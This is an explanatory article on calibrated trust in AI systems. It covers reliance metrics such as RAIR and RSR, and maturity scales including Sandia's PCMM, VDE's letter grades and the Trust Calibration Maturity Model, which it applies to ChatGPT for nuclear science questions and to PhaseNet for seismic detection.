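# Maturity models for reporting how trustworthy an AI system is

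## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

An analyst asks an AI system a question about nuclear science and gets a fluent answer that includes a figure. She can put the figure in her briefing, check it elsewhere first, or leave it out. The fluency doesn't help her decide, because wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. Checking every answer would take up the time she hoped to save.

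A trustworthiness report is meant to help a user decide which of an AI system's answers to accept. It describes how well the system does her kind of task, where it fails, and how thoroughly anyone has examined it. She reads it before she starts, and ideally she then accepts more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The report has failed if it only makes her feel more or less favorable towards the system.

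Such reports take several forms. A model card is a short structured document that lists a model's intended use, test results and limits. A label reduces an assessment to a mark or a grade. A maturity scale has ordered levels with written criteria, which an assessor uses to record how thoroughly people have examined a system on each of several dimensions. The main example for AI is the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which researchers at Sandia and Los Alamos published in 2025.

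*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the 1980s, when researchers found that people accepted plainly wrong advice from computer decision aids and that operators elsewhere ignored control systems they should have heeded. The review also found that the field still has no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

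### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to let a system's output shape a decision. Trustworthiness is how well the system does a given task and meets the user's needs in it. Trust calibration is the match between the two for that task.

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that the literature uses "trustworthiness" both for an attribute of the system and for what a person believes about it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish the two by calling the belief "perceived trustworthiness".

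Trustworthiness depends on who relies on the system, even when it is treated as a property of the system itself. In one example from Schlicker and colleagues, a novice might reasonably accept a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better than that alone might want 95%. In another, a system classifies skin cancers with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90%, the same software is trustworthy for the first and untrustworthy for the second.

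Reliance is whether a user follows, checks or rejects the output. Over-reliance means following wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004), which most later work builds on. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with intentions in between. Many factors can keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes take advice despite reservations about its source, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier research. A client who distrusts a bank adviser may still decide that the advice is the best option available.

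### Why more trust is not the goal

Lee and See begin with cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until they ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A campaign to raise trust might have helped at the mills, but it would have made things worse on the ship.

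They plot the system's capability along one axis and the user's trust along the other. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse, while distrust lies below it and leads to disuse. They also define resolution as how finely trust tracks capability, so resolution is poor if a large change in capability barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is whether the user's trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. An analyst who trusts a system equally for summarising a paper and for recalling a half-life may have the right level of trust on average and still get most of the half-lives wrong.

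In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that trust requires risk, so an analyst who has nothing to lose from a wrong answer isn't trusting the system. They also argue that trust always concerns a specific "contract", an expectation about what the system will do, which may involve accuracy, privacy or something else. Asking whether people trust an AI system is therefore incomplete without specifying what they trust it to do.

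They argue that a user can reasonably rely on a model with poor average accuracy in some cases if she can tell when it is likely to be right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip, but is usually right about one group of loan applicants and usually wrong about another. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the user can rely on the model for the first group, even though its average accuracy hasn't changed.

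They also distinguish warranted trust, which is caused by the system's actual trustworthiness, from unwarranted trust, which has some other cause. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) describe testing for this difference by changing the system's quality and checking whether users' trust changes with it. If the developer switches to a worse model without telling the analyst and the analyst's trust doesn't change, that trust wasn't based on the model's quality, even if its level was about right before the switch.

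If a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, one could reasonably object that the person should simply follow the machine. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, agree when errors are random. If no pattern separates wrong answers from right ones, the best policy is always to follow whichever party is better on average. Judging case by case helps only when at least some of the errors are systematic. Likewise, a trustworthiness report can describe where a system fails only if the failures follow a pattern.

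### Following right and wrong advice

The simplest measures are how often a user follows correct advice and how often she follows incorrect advice. The difference between these two rates is called her discrimination.

In an invented example, an analyst has 100 questions, each with many possible answers, and an AI system gets 80 right and 20 wrong. When she rejects the system's answer, she works out her own and is right 60% of the time, whether or not the system was right.

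With no report, she follows 72 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. She answers the other 10 questions herself, gets 6 right, and finishes with 78 correct answers. If she first reads a general warning that AI systems make mistakes, she follows 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, answers 30 questions herself, gets 18 right, and finishes with 74. If she instead reads a note that lists the kinds of question on which this system tends to fail, she follows 76 right answers and only 6 wrong ones, answers 18 herself, and finishes with about 87.

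| What she reads | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 points | 78 |
| General warning | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 points | 74 |
| Note on limits | 76 of 80 (95%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 65 points | about 87 |

The warning made her equally wary of right and wrong answers, so she ended up with fewer correct answers overall, even though she had been accepting 90% of the wrong ones. She stopped accepting 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Alone, she would answer correctly 60% of the time, so she lost an average of 0.4 correct answers for each right answer she rejected and gained 0.6 for each wrong one. Her expected net loss was 4 correct answers.

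A blanket warning can sometimes help. If the analyst were right 90% of the time on her own, the same warning would raise her accuracy when using the system from 81% to 83%, because she would be better at the job than the system. Whether the warning helps depends on which of them is better, and a general warning contains no information about that.

Always following the system would have given her 80. With no report she does slightly worse than that. With the note she does better than either she or the system could do alone, which is the threshold Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance. The example slightly overstates the note's benefit, because in practice the questions the system gets wrong will often be hard for her too, and rejecting a wrong answer helps less if she cannot replace it with a right one.

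The benefit of rejecting a wrong answer also depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, rejection leaves only the right answer, but when there are many possible answers, the person still has to find the right one and may fail to.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The example also assumes that an observer can see when the analyst is following the system. Usually an experimenter sees only the analyst's final answer, and people often reach the same answer as the AI on their own. Schemmer and colleagues object to plain follow rates because the rates don't separate reliance from this kind of overlap.

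The invented figures show how badly this can mislead. With no report, the analyst would have reached 48 of the system's 80 right answers unaided. She adopts 90% of the other 32, so her final answer matches the system's on about 96% of the questions it gets right. On the questions it gets wrong, the match is 90%, assuming her own mistakes never coincide with the system's. The 6-point gap looks like discrimination, but she is not discriminating. After the general warning, the same calculation gives 88% and 70%, a gap of 18 points. An experimenter who logged only final answers would wrongly conclude that the warning had tripled her discrimination.

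The remedy is to make people answer first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. Schemmer and colleagues discard the cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, and compute two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user started wrong, the AI was right and the user switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the user started wrong and the AI was right.
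- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user started right, the AI was wrong and the user kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the user started right and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. In the example, 32 cases count towards RAIR and 12 towards RSR. If the analyst is equally likely to defer whether or not her first answer was right, her RAIR and RSR are 90% and 10% with no report, 70% and 30% after the warning, and 95% and 70% after the note. The warning raised her RSR by 20 points but lowered her RAIR by 20, while the note raised both.

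A user can easily score well on either ratio alone without relying on the AI appropriately. Someone who follows all advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised RAIR and lowered RSR, which would have looked like a success if only RAIR had been measured. Overall scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by two to four points, with no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

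These measures have limitations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 had people answer before seeing the system's answer. Analysts rarely do this at work, so the experiments differ from the job. Twenty of the studies also recruited novices, mostly crowd workers. Nearly all the metrics assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that a user either accepts or rejects it. Generated text can be right in one paragraph and wrong in another, and they found very little work on measuring reliance on output like that.

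Definitions of over-reliance also vary. Suppose a user's initial answer is wrong, the AI's advice is also wrong, and the user's final answer is wrong. One common scheme counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the advice did not lead the user to abandon a right answer. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance from the same behaviour, so readers should check the denominators before comparing them.

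### What users believe about the system

An easier measure does not involve giving the analyst any advice. She estimates how many of the system's next 100 answers will be right, and the evaluator subtracts the number that actually are. If she estimates 95 but only 80 are right, she overestimates by 15 points. If the general warning lowers her estimate to 65, she underestimates by 15 points.

The correct value for this gap is zero, but this is still a weak test. A user who correctly estimates 80 may not know which 80, and then the best she can do is accept everything and finish with 80. The question is much more informative when the experimenter asks it separately for each kind of task, because it then measures specificity in Lee and See's sense as well as the overall level.

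Trust questionnaires are more popular but harder to interpret. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. If the average were 4.4 for a system that is right 80% of the time, nobody could say whether that was too high, because no point on the scale corresponds to 80%. Calibration is a match between trust and trustworthiness, and the questionnaire measures only trust. It also yields a single number for the whole system, so it cannot show whether a user separates good answers from bad. In the invented case, the general warning would presumably lower the rating, and a researcher worried about overtrust might report a success even though the analyst lost four correct answers.

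The ratings have some connection with behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with AI advice, though agreement is not the same as good judgement. Behaviour can also change when ratings barely do. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, while average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate.

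A trust score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated. A questionnaire is more useful when the researcher also varies the quality of the system. If people give the better version higher ratings, their trust is at least responding to the difference in quality.

### How people judge trustworthiness

Nobody observes trustworthiness directly, so the analyst infers it from cues such as an accuracy figure in the manual, the look of the interface, a company logo or a colleague's remark. Schlicker and colleagues borrow a model from the psychology of how people judge each other's personalities, and propose that the accuracy of her judgement depends on four conditions. The cue has to be relevant, meaning that it varies with trustworthiness, and it has to be available to her. She also has to notice it and give it the right weight.

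Any of these can fail while the others hold. The quality of the training data is relevant, but users often have no access to it. A developer may publish the information behind a faint link that users overlook. Lay people seem to give more weight to a handful of their own experiences with a system than to the results of large-scale testing. A human-like manner can raise trust considerably, even though developers can add one to any system, good or bad. A model card mainly deals with availability and does not ensure that the analyst notices the warning on its second page or knows what to make of it.

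Many cues come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and a trustworthiness report is one. They save the analyst from repeating the tests herself, but each reflects the standards of whoever produced it. For example, a developer might give a certifier only an accuracy figure and leave out recall, the share of relevant items that the system finds. The certifier then issues a label by its own criteria, and a manager who sees the label recommends the system to the analyst. By then, "trustworthy" may mean something quite different from what she needs, and neither she nor the manager can easily tell.

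In Liao and Sundar's account, people process a cue either by evaluating it carefully or by applying a rule of thumb, which they fall back on when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation for careful evaluation. A certificate may prompt the rule that authorities know best. An explanation may prompt the rule that a system that can explain itself must be competent, and the user may never examine the explanation. Rules of thumb are unavoidable and not always wrong, so on this view part of the designer's job is to make the ones people will use anyway lead to accurate judgments. For example, people tend to anchor on first impressions, so it makes sense to show them performance information when they first use the system.

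Their standard for a good cue has three parts. The developer must use it truthfully, it must reflect a real attribute of the system, and it must lead the intended users to well-calibrated judgements. To protect truthful use, they suggest that the industry favour expensive cues, such as audit trails and certification by established boards, because a dishonest developer would find them harder to fake than an accuracy figure on a web page. They concede that this could exclude smaller firms. The third part is the hardest to establish, because it requires varying the system's quality and checking whether users' judgements change with it, and a result from one group of users may not hold for another.

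## Where maturity scales come from and what their scores mean

The analyst has to know what the few numbers in a maturity profile mean before she can use them. Engineers scored software, spacecraft parts and computer simulations this way long before anyone scored an AI system, and they had trouble agreeing on what the scores meant.

Work on the Capability Maturity Model began in 1987 to improve software quality. The model places an organisation on one of five levels, from improvised work at the bottom to continuous improvement at the top. NASA's Technology Readiness Levels, from the late 1980s, rate a technology on nine levels. At the first level, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, and at the ninth, the finished system has worked on real missions. These levels help a buyer judge how risky it is to depend on a technology that is still in development.

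### The Predictive Capability Maturity Model

Sandia, one of the two laboratories behind the TCMM, uses computer simulations to predict how nuclear weapons and other engineered systems will behave, sometimes in conditions that nobody can test. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007), Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano describe trying existing scales on such simulations. One scale for checking code included the steps "It has a name" and "It has a new name". Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether a score described the quality of the work or of the result.

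Their own scale, the PCMM, rates a simulation on six elements for one stated application. Two are how much of the real object's geometry the model represents and how far it relies on physics instead of curves fitted to data. Code verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly, and solution verification assesses how large the numerical and human errors in the results are. Model validation compares predictions with experiments. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far uncertain inputs could shift the predictions.

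Each element receives a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, confidence rests on the judgement and experience of the people who ran the simulation. At level 1 they have made some informal assessment, and at level 2 some formal assessment with peer review. At level 3 the assessment is formal throughout, and independent reviewers have checked essentially all of it. The 2007 report's summary requires outside reviewers at level 2, but its main text accepts colleagues.

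Each element has its own criteria. For model validation, a team at level 0 has made few or no comparisons with measurements. At level 1, it has made some, but for quantities or conditions that are not directly relevant to the application. At level 2, it has measured the accuracy of some key predictions. At level 3, it has measured the accuracy of all the important predictions in conditions close to those of the application, and has made most of the system-level predictions before seeing the experimental results. Each level also requires a team to meet the criteria for the levels below it. If a team meets only half of the level 2 criteria, the assessor can give it 1.5.

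Validation and uncertainty quantification can each score at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. If nobody has checked for numerical errors, a good match between prediction and experiment could come from two errors cancelling out, so even a very careful comparison cannot score a 3.

### Examination and accuracy

The PCMM rates how well people have built and examined a simulation, not whether its predictions are accurate enough for the job. Oberkampf and colleagues stress this because users commonly take a rising score to mean that accuracy is improving.

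In their example, a simulation scores [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] on the six elements. The team then runs it many times with different values for the strength of some welded joints and finds that the predictions vary a lot. The last score rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate than before, but the decision maker now knows how far weak welds could shift them, so she might reasonably trust the predictions less even though the score has gone up.

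Similarly, an AI system that thorough testing shows to be right 60% of the time could earn a higher level than an untested system that is right 95% of the time. The analyst can use the level to judge how much to believe an accuracy figure, but she still needs the figure.

The PCMM doesn't entirely separate how thoroughly a model was assessed from how good the model is. Its geometry and physics levels rise as the model becomes more faithful, and level 3 in solution verification requires numerical errors to be small. Oberkampf and colleagues defend the requirement for small errors by arguing that a comparison with an experiment tests the physics only if numerical error doesn't obscure the result. Model validation does keep the two separate, so a team can reach level 3 with a careful comparison that shows poor agreement.

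### Assessed and required levels

Whether a score of 1 is good enough depends on what the application needs. Oberkampf and colleagues want assessors to score first, considering the project's requirements as little as possible, so that the assessment stays objective. The project team then uses the same criteria to choose a required level for each element. In their example, three elements score one or two levels below the required level, and one scores three levels below.

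| Element | Assessed | Required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Physics and materials | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Model validation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A manager can use the last column to decide where to put money and staff. Costs rise steeply with each level, so aiming for 3 everywhere would be wasteful. The paper also reports that customers (the people who use a simulation's results) had difficulty saying what they required, and that asking them started useful conversations.

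An analyst could treat an AI profile the same way. She might accept a low level of testing for a system that drafts background paragraphs, but require a high level before she copies a half-life from a system's output into a briefing.

### Why the scores have no total

Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against averaging the six scores, because the elements are unlike one another and a high score on one does not make up for a low score on another. They compare averaging the scores to estimating the breaking strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. A simulation with excellent code and no validation could get a mediocre average even though nobody has compared its results with reality.

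Averaging also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, but they are only ordinal. A 2 ranks above a 1, but the distance between them has no fixed size. Suppose simulation A scores 3 on code verification and 0 on validation, while simulation B scores 2 on both. A averages 1.5 and B averages 2, so B looks better. If the same four levels were numbered 0, 1, 2 and 5, to reflect that full independent review is an especially big step, their order would not change, but A would average 2.5 and B would still average 2. Nothing in the written criteria makes either numbering more correct, so the averages cannot settle which simulation is better.

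Oberkampf and colleagues expected managers to demand a summary anyway. As a fallback, they suggest reporting the minimum, mean and maximum of all the scores together. They illustrate this with a system made of four subsystems.

| Element | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 | Subsystem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Physics and materials | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Code verification | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
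| Solution verification | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model validation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The 24 scores add up to 25.5, so the mean is 25.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.06. The lowest score is 0 and the highest is 2, which gives the triple [0.0, 1.1, 2.0].

The minimum is the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on how far apart the levels are, and a minimum of zero prompts the reader to ask what went wrong. The mean still has the same defects as any other average.

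The triple [0.0, 1.1, 2.0] also doesn't show that the table has three zeros in two subsystems, or that no subsystem scores above 1 on either kind of verification. If the team raised two of the three zeros to 2, the triple would change only to [0.0, 1.2, 2.0]. The whole table is therefore more useful to readers who can see it.

### How the PCMM worked in practice

By 2013 Sandia had revised the scale twice, adding detail to the elements and asking for better evidence. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) found that assessments still varied widely between teams. Sometimes a single analyst filled in the table quickly, while other times analysts, developers and experimentalists met repeatedly until they agreed on the scores. The criteria were vague enough that even specialists could read them in several ways.

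The assessments also seemed to have little impact. Their main effect was that members of assessment teams talked to each other more. The assessments changed a programme or improved communication with the customer in only a limited number of areas. Some participants were glad to have taken part, while others thought that "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me", though a customer's trust may not be warranted.

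People had also come to read the levels as grades. Staff seemed to follow an unwritten rule that a simulation needed level 2 to support nuclear weapons work. Hills and colleagues reject this rule because simulations with lower scores often give decision makers useful information. The original table was meant to keep assessment separate from requirements, but it had encouraged people to read the levels as grades because its column headings associated level 0 with low-consequence scoping studies and level 3 with high-consequence certification.

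Hills and colleagues drew on their own experience with the PCMM and the opinions of other participants, including some of the PCMM's most vocal sceptics. These accounts are good evidence that practice was inconsistent, but they don't show how much two teams' scores for the same simulation would differ.

They made several changes:

- **Assessment teams.** Each team had to include at least one analyst, customer, developer, experimentalist and PCMM specialist.
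- **Training.** The specialists took six sessions, nine hours in all.
- **Criteria.** The new version explains what a team must add to move from one level to the next.
- **Names.** "Level" replaced "Maturity Level", and the headings about consequences disappeared.
- **Customer element.** A new element rates how well the team understands what the customer needs.

Four teams tried an intermediate version that did not yet include the customer element. They found the process valuable and reported better communication, including with customers. They also found consensus hard to reach, and some feedback was that the method was too complicated and too subjective. Customers were sometimes unwilling to name the level they wanted and tended to defer to the simulation experts. When customers defer, the people who do the work also set the standard for it, which weakens the comparison between assessed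 and required levels.

Hills and colleagues also repeat an earlier Sandia warning against summary indexes, which lose too much information and suggest a precision that is likely to mislead. Six years later, the Sandia training course *Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Eckert, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) similarly says that the PCMM is not "an absolute number or a score". It presents the PCMM as a guided team discussion, with perhaps an hour for each of the original six elements, after a preliminary question about the customer's needs.

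The best-documented benefit of the PCMM was that people who took part in an assessment learned where they had little evidence by arguing about it. An analyst who receives a finished profile of an AI system did not take part in the discussion that produced it, so she needs to see the evidence behind each score.

### Letter grades for products

VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, chose letters instead of numbers. It planned a scale from A to G, modelled on the energy labels on household appliances, with separate grades for categories such as transparency, fairness and robustness (VDE, 2022). Hallensleben (2023), who led the project, gives "Privacy A, Transparency D, Fairness B" as an example.

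The resulting specification is VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (VDE SPEC 90012, 2022). VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, which form a tree. In an invented example, the value is transparency, and one criterion under it is documentation of the training data. An indicator could be whether the developer recorded where the data came from. The observables would be the possible findings, such as a complete record, a partial record or no record. The assessor starts with the observables and works up the tree to a letter grade for the value.

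VDE intends the scheme for products that need an especially high level of trust. Buyers can also use it to state requirements. For example, a hospital could require at least a B for privacy, which would work much like the PCMM's required levels.

Two assessors are more likely to agree when using the tree than the early PCMM, because they judge whether a record exists rather than whether a team has made "some formal assessment". But a single letter for transparency still combines several unlike criteria, so the rating for each value has the same problem as the chain. Most people would also probably take "Fairness A" to mean that the system is fair, whereas a 3 for model validation in the PCMM means only that people have thoroughly compared the predictions with experiments.

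### Scores for companies

Many AI maturity models rate a company. *Measuring Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Schaschek and Engel, 2023) proposed such a model because recent ones dealt with trustworthiness only at the highest level. Schaschek and Engel wanted companies to consider trustworthiness throughout the life of an AI system.

In *AI Trust Framework and Maturity Model*, Mylrea and Robinson (2023) score a company's controls, which are the procedures it uses to manage risk. A control scores 0 if the company has done nothing about it, 1 if the company has documented it, 2 if a person also actively manages it, and 3 if the company also tests it continuously. In their example, a fictitious maker of a popular chatbot scores 3 for transparency and accountability, 2 for manual reviews for anomalies, 2 for protection against poisoned training data, and 1 for tracking where its data came from.

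None of these scores measures how often the chatbot answers a question about nuclear science correctly. A company could run every control well and still sell a system that is poor at this task, and its score would be the same for its best product and its worst. A customer may still learn something about the future from the scores, since a company that tests its controls continuously is presumably more likely to notice when an update breaks something.

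Standards also differ in whether they assess organisations or individual AI applications. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue examines individual applications on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system, so it doesn't automatically show that a company's products comply with the EU's AI Act.

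### Is a higher level always better?

Some researchers have come to doubt maturity ladders altogether. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners, each from a different organisation, about how they decide to trust generative AI in software engineering. Two of the researchers had previously published a five-level ladder, but after the interviews the team concluded that it hid more than it revealed and replaced it with what they call a health check.

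The health check has eight dimensions with five levels each. Five dimensions describe the system, including how much authority the AI has and how people check its work. Three describe the organisation, including its policies and whether its staff are keeping their skills. The health check has no total score and no standard path upwards, and it does not treat a higher level as inherently better.

Bosch and colleagues place two teams at level 3 for assurance, one that makes driver-assistance software and one that makes crew-planning software for airlines. Level 3 is far too low for the driver-assistance team because it works towards a target of one failure in 100 million hours, but it may be enough for the crew-planning team, which can watch the results in use and correct them.

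Bosch and colleagues propose that trustworthiness depends on whether the AI's authority matches the safeguards around it. If the AI has more authority than the safeguards support, the organisation takes risks that it cannot control. In one government organisation, about 94% of development staff used generative AI tools daily while it was still updating its policies. An organisation can also have more safeguards than it needs. A bank in the study had strong controls around an AI that only made suggestions, and accepted slower work in return for lower risk.

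The interviews fit this hypothesis, but nobody has yet tested whether better-matched organisations have fewer incidents. Some of the upper levels are based on what people hoped to reach. For example, no one interviewed had given an AI the highest level of authority.

Their argument against a single ladder is persuasive, but it is weaker against ordered levels. The health check itself uses an ordered scale for every dimension. The PCMM also reports a profile without a total, and its required levels can handle the two cases above, because the driver-assistance and crew-planning teams have the same assessed level but different required levels.

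Whether higher is better also depends on what the scale measures. A higher level can be worse if the scale measures how much authority an AI has. But if it measures how thoroughly a system has been examined, and each level adds to the criteria of the level below, a higher level gives someone who only reads the results at least as much evidence. The extra examination may not be worth the developer's effort, but that is a reason to set a lower requirement.

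Part of the objection still applies to the PCMM, because teams do not always meet the criteria in the order that the levels assume. For example, independent reviewers may have checked a validation study, as level 3 requires, even though its experiments were run in conditions unlike those of the application, which is typical of level 1. No whole number describes that study well, and a score of 1.5 does not show which criteria it met. The assessor can solve this by listing the criteria that the team has met beside each score.

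## The Trust Calibration Maturity Model and two systems scored with it

The TCMM does for AI systems roughly what the PCMM does for simulations. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) explains the scale and scores two systems with it, ChatGPT for answering nuclear science questions and PhaseNet for detecting seismic waves in Italy.

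They propose three uses. A user could read the profile alongside performance figures to decide how far to trust the system. An organisation could set the levels it requires and track progress towards them. Researchers could look for levels that a task requires but no system has reached, and work out what is missing.

### The trust factors behind the scale

The TCMM turns an earlier framework of factors that affect trust into something an assessor can score. That framework summarises the research literature of its time and draws on work at Sandia by Stracuzzi and Speed (2020), in *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*. Stracuzzi and Speed argue that people can trust software inappropriately, or trust it appropriately and still use it badly. They criticise what they call the prevailing hypothesis among developers of analytic software, that people don't use the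 software because they don't trust it. Developers who believe this expect that better results or fuller explanations will always lead to trust, and trust to use and good decisions.

They also list influences that lie mostly outside the software, such as workload, time limits, the consequences of a mistake, the user's past experience and whether she could do the task alone. The TCMM leaves most of these out and concentrates on the system:

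- Performance characterisation is how well people have measured the system's performance on the task, including the uncertainty in those measurements.
- Bias and robustness quantification is how well they have measured its systematic errors and its ability to cope with changed inputs.
- Transparency is how well users and developers can understand how the system produces its output.
- Safety and security cover harm that the system could cause, such as through misuse, and harm that others could do to it, such as by tampering.
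- Usability is how easily and effectively the intended users can work with the system.

### How an expert scores a system

The assessor first names the user, the user task (the person's job) and the target task (the part of that job the AI system does). In the ChatGPT example, the user is a nonproliferation analyst whose task is to evaluate reports and judge whether what they describe is consistent with nonproliferation agreements. The target task is only to answer questions about nuclear science.

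A system can do well on the target task without helping much with the user task. For example, ChatGPT might give an analyst the right enrichment level for a type of reactor fuel when her real difficulty is deciding whether to believe the report she is reading.

An expert who knows the system then scores each dimension separately. At level 1, nobody has addressed the dimension. Level 2 requires basic work, level 3 systematic work and level 4 comprehensive work. Usability levels, for example, range from an interface only developers can use to one that adapts to the individual user.

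To reach a level, the system has to meet all of its criteria. As a formula, the score on a dimension is

level = max { k ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4} : the system meets every criterion at levels up to k }

Level 1 is the floor. It mostly describes things that are absent, so every system gets at least a 1.

Steinmetz and colleagues word this differently, telling the assessor to assign "only the lowest level entirely satisfied", which conflicts with their examples. ChatGPT's interface meets the criteria for levels 2 and 3, so on a literal reading it could score no more than 2 for usability, but they give it a 3. They evidently mean the highest level at which the system meets all the criteria for that level and every level below it.

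The assessor can also note criteria the system meets above its final level. Both published profiles do this by placing short pieces of evidence in the columns for the levels they support.

### ChatGPT for nuclear science questions

Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4.

| Dimension | Level | What decided the score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | General test results, but none for nuclear science, and no uncertainty figures for the user |
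| Bias and robustness | 2 | Some general studies, but no systematic measurement on nuclear science questions |
| Transparency | 1 | Users cannot access the model's weights |
| Safety and security | 2 | OpenAI does not publish its detailed security test results, receives the user's inputs and keeps the training data private |
| Usability | 3 | Intuitive interface, useful documentation, customisation and user feedback |

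The only evidence on performance was two rankings. ChatGPT came 32nd on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, and 7th on the LMSYS arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. An analyst can't tell from either ranking how often GPT-4 gets a half-life wrong. She would have to assume that good general performance transfers to nuclear science, and Steinmetz and colleagues wanted that assumption tested before they would give a score of 3.

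There was little to test the system with. They name NuclearQA, a set of 100 questions, as almost the only public dataset of its kind, and a test that small gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a system got 80 of the 100 right, its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The profile thus supports the third proposed use, because it shows a research need for more nuclear science questions.

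Transparency received the lowest score. ChatGPT will explain an answer if the user asks, which counts towards level 2. But the score stayed at 1 because users cannot access the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and some techniques for studying a model's workings require them.

ChatGPT's guardrails against misuse were good enough for level 3 in safety and security. OpenAI also red-teamed new models before release, meaning that testers tried to make them misbehave. It did not publish the detailed results, so users had to take its word for them. Users also had to send their questions to OpenAI, which is a weakness if they don't trust the company.

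### PhaseNet for Italian earthquakes

PhaseNet is a neural network that finds seismic phases, the distinct groups of waves that reach a sensor after an earthquake or explosion. It takes continuous recordings from ground sensors and estimates the probability that each stretch contains a particular phase rather than just noise. Seismologists use the results as the first step in identifying an event.

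The user in this example is a seismic analyst who detects events in Italy. The target task is to find phases in recorded Italian data, outside day-to-day monitoring. The system is an ensemble of PhaseNet models that researchers trained on regional subsets of INSTANCE, a public Italian dataset. Using several models also let them estimate the uncertainty in the results.

| Dimension | Level | What decided the score |
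|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 3 | Results with uncertainty estimates on the target data |
| Bias and robustness | 1 | Some measurement of bias, but none of robustness |
| Transparency | 2 | Open weights and training process, which experts can study by experiment |
| Safety and security | 1 | No guardrails for users and no attention to security |
| Usability | 1 | Users need to know Python and PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks |

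The performance score is based on figures such as a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05, meaning that the system finds about 80% of the phases, give or take 5 percentage points. From this, the Italian analyst knows roughly how many phases she will miss. ChatGPT's profile contains no comparable figures, so the nonproliferation analyst doesn't know how many wrong answers to expect.

The usability score depends on what the assessor counts as part of the system. The SeisBench toolbox makes PhaseNet easier to run without changing the model or its accuracy, and Steinmetz and colleagues write that the score could rise to 2 for someone who used the toolbox.

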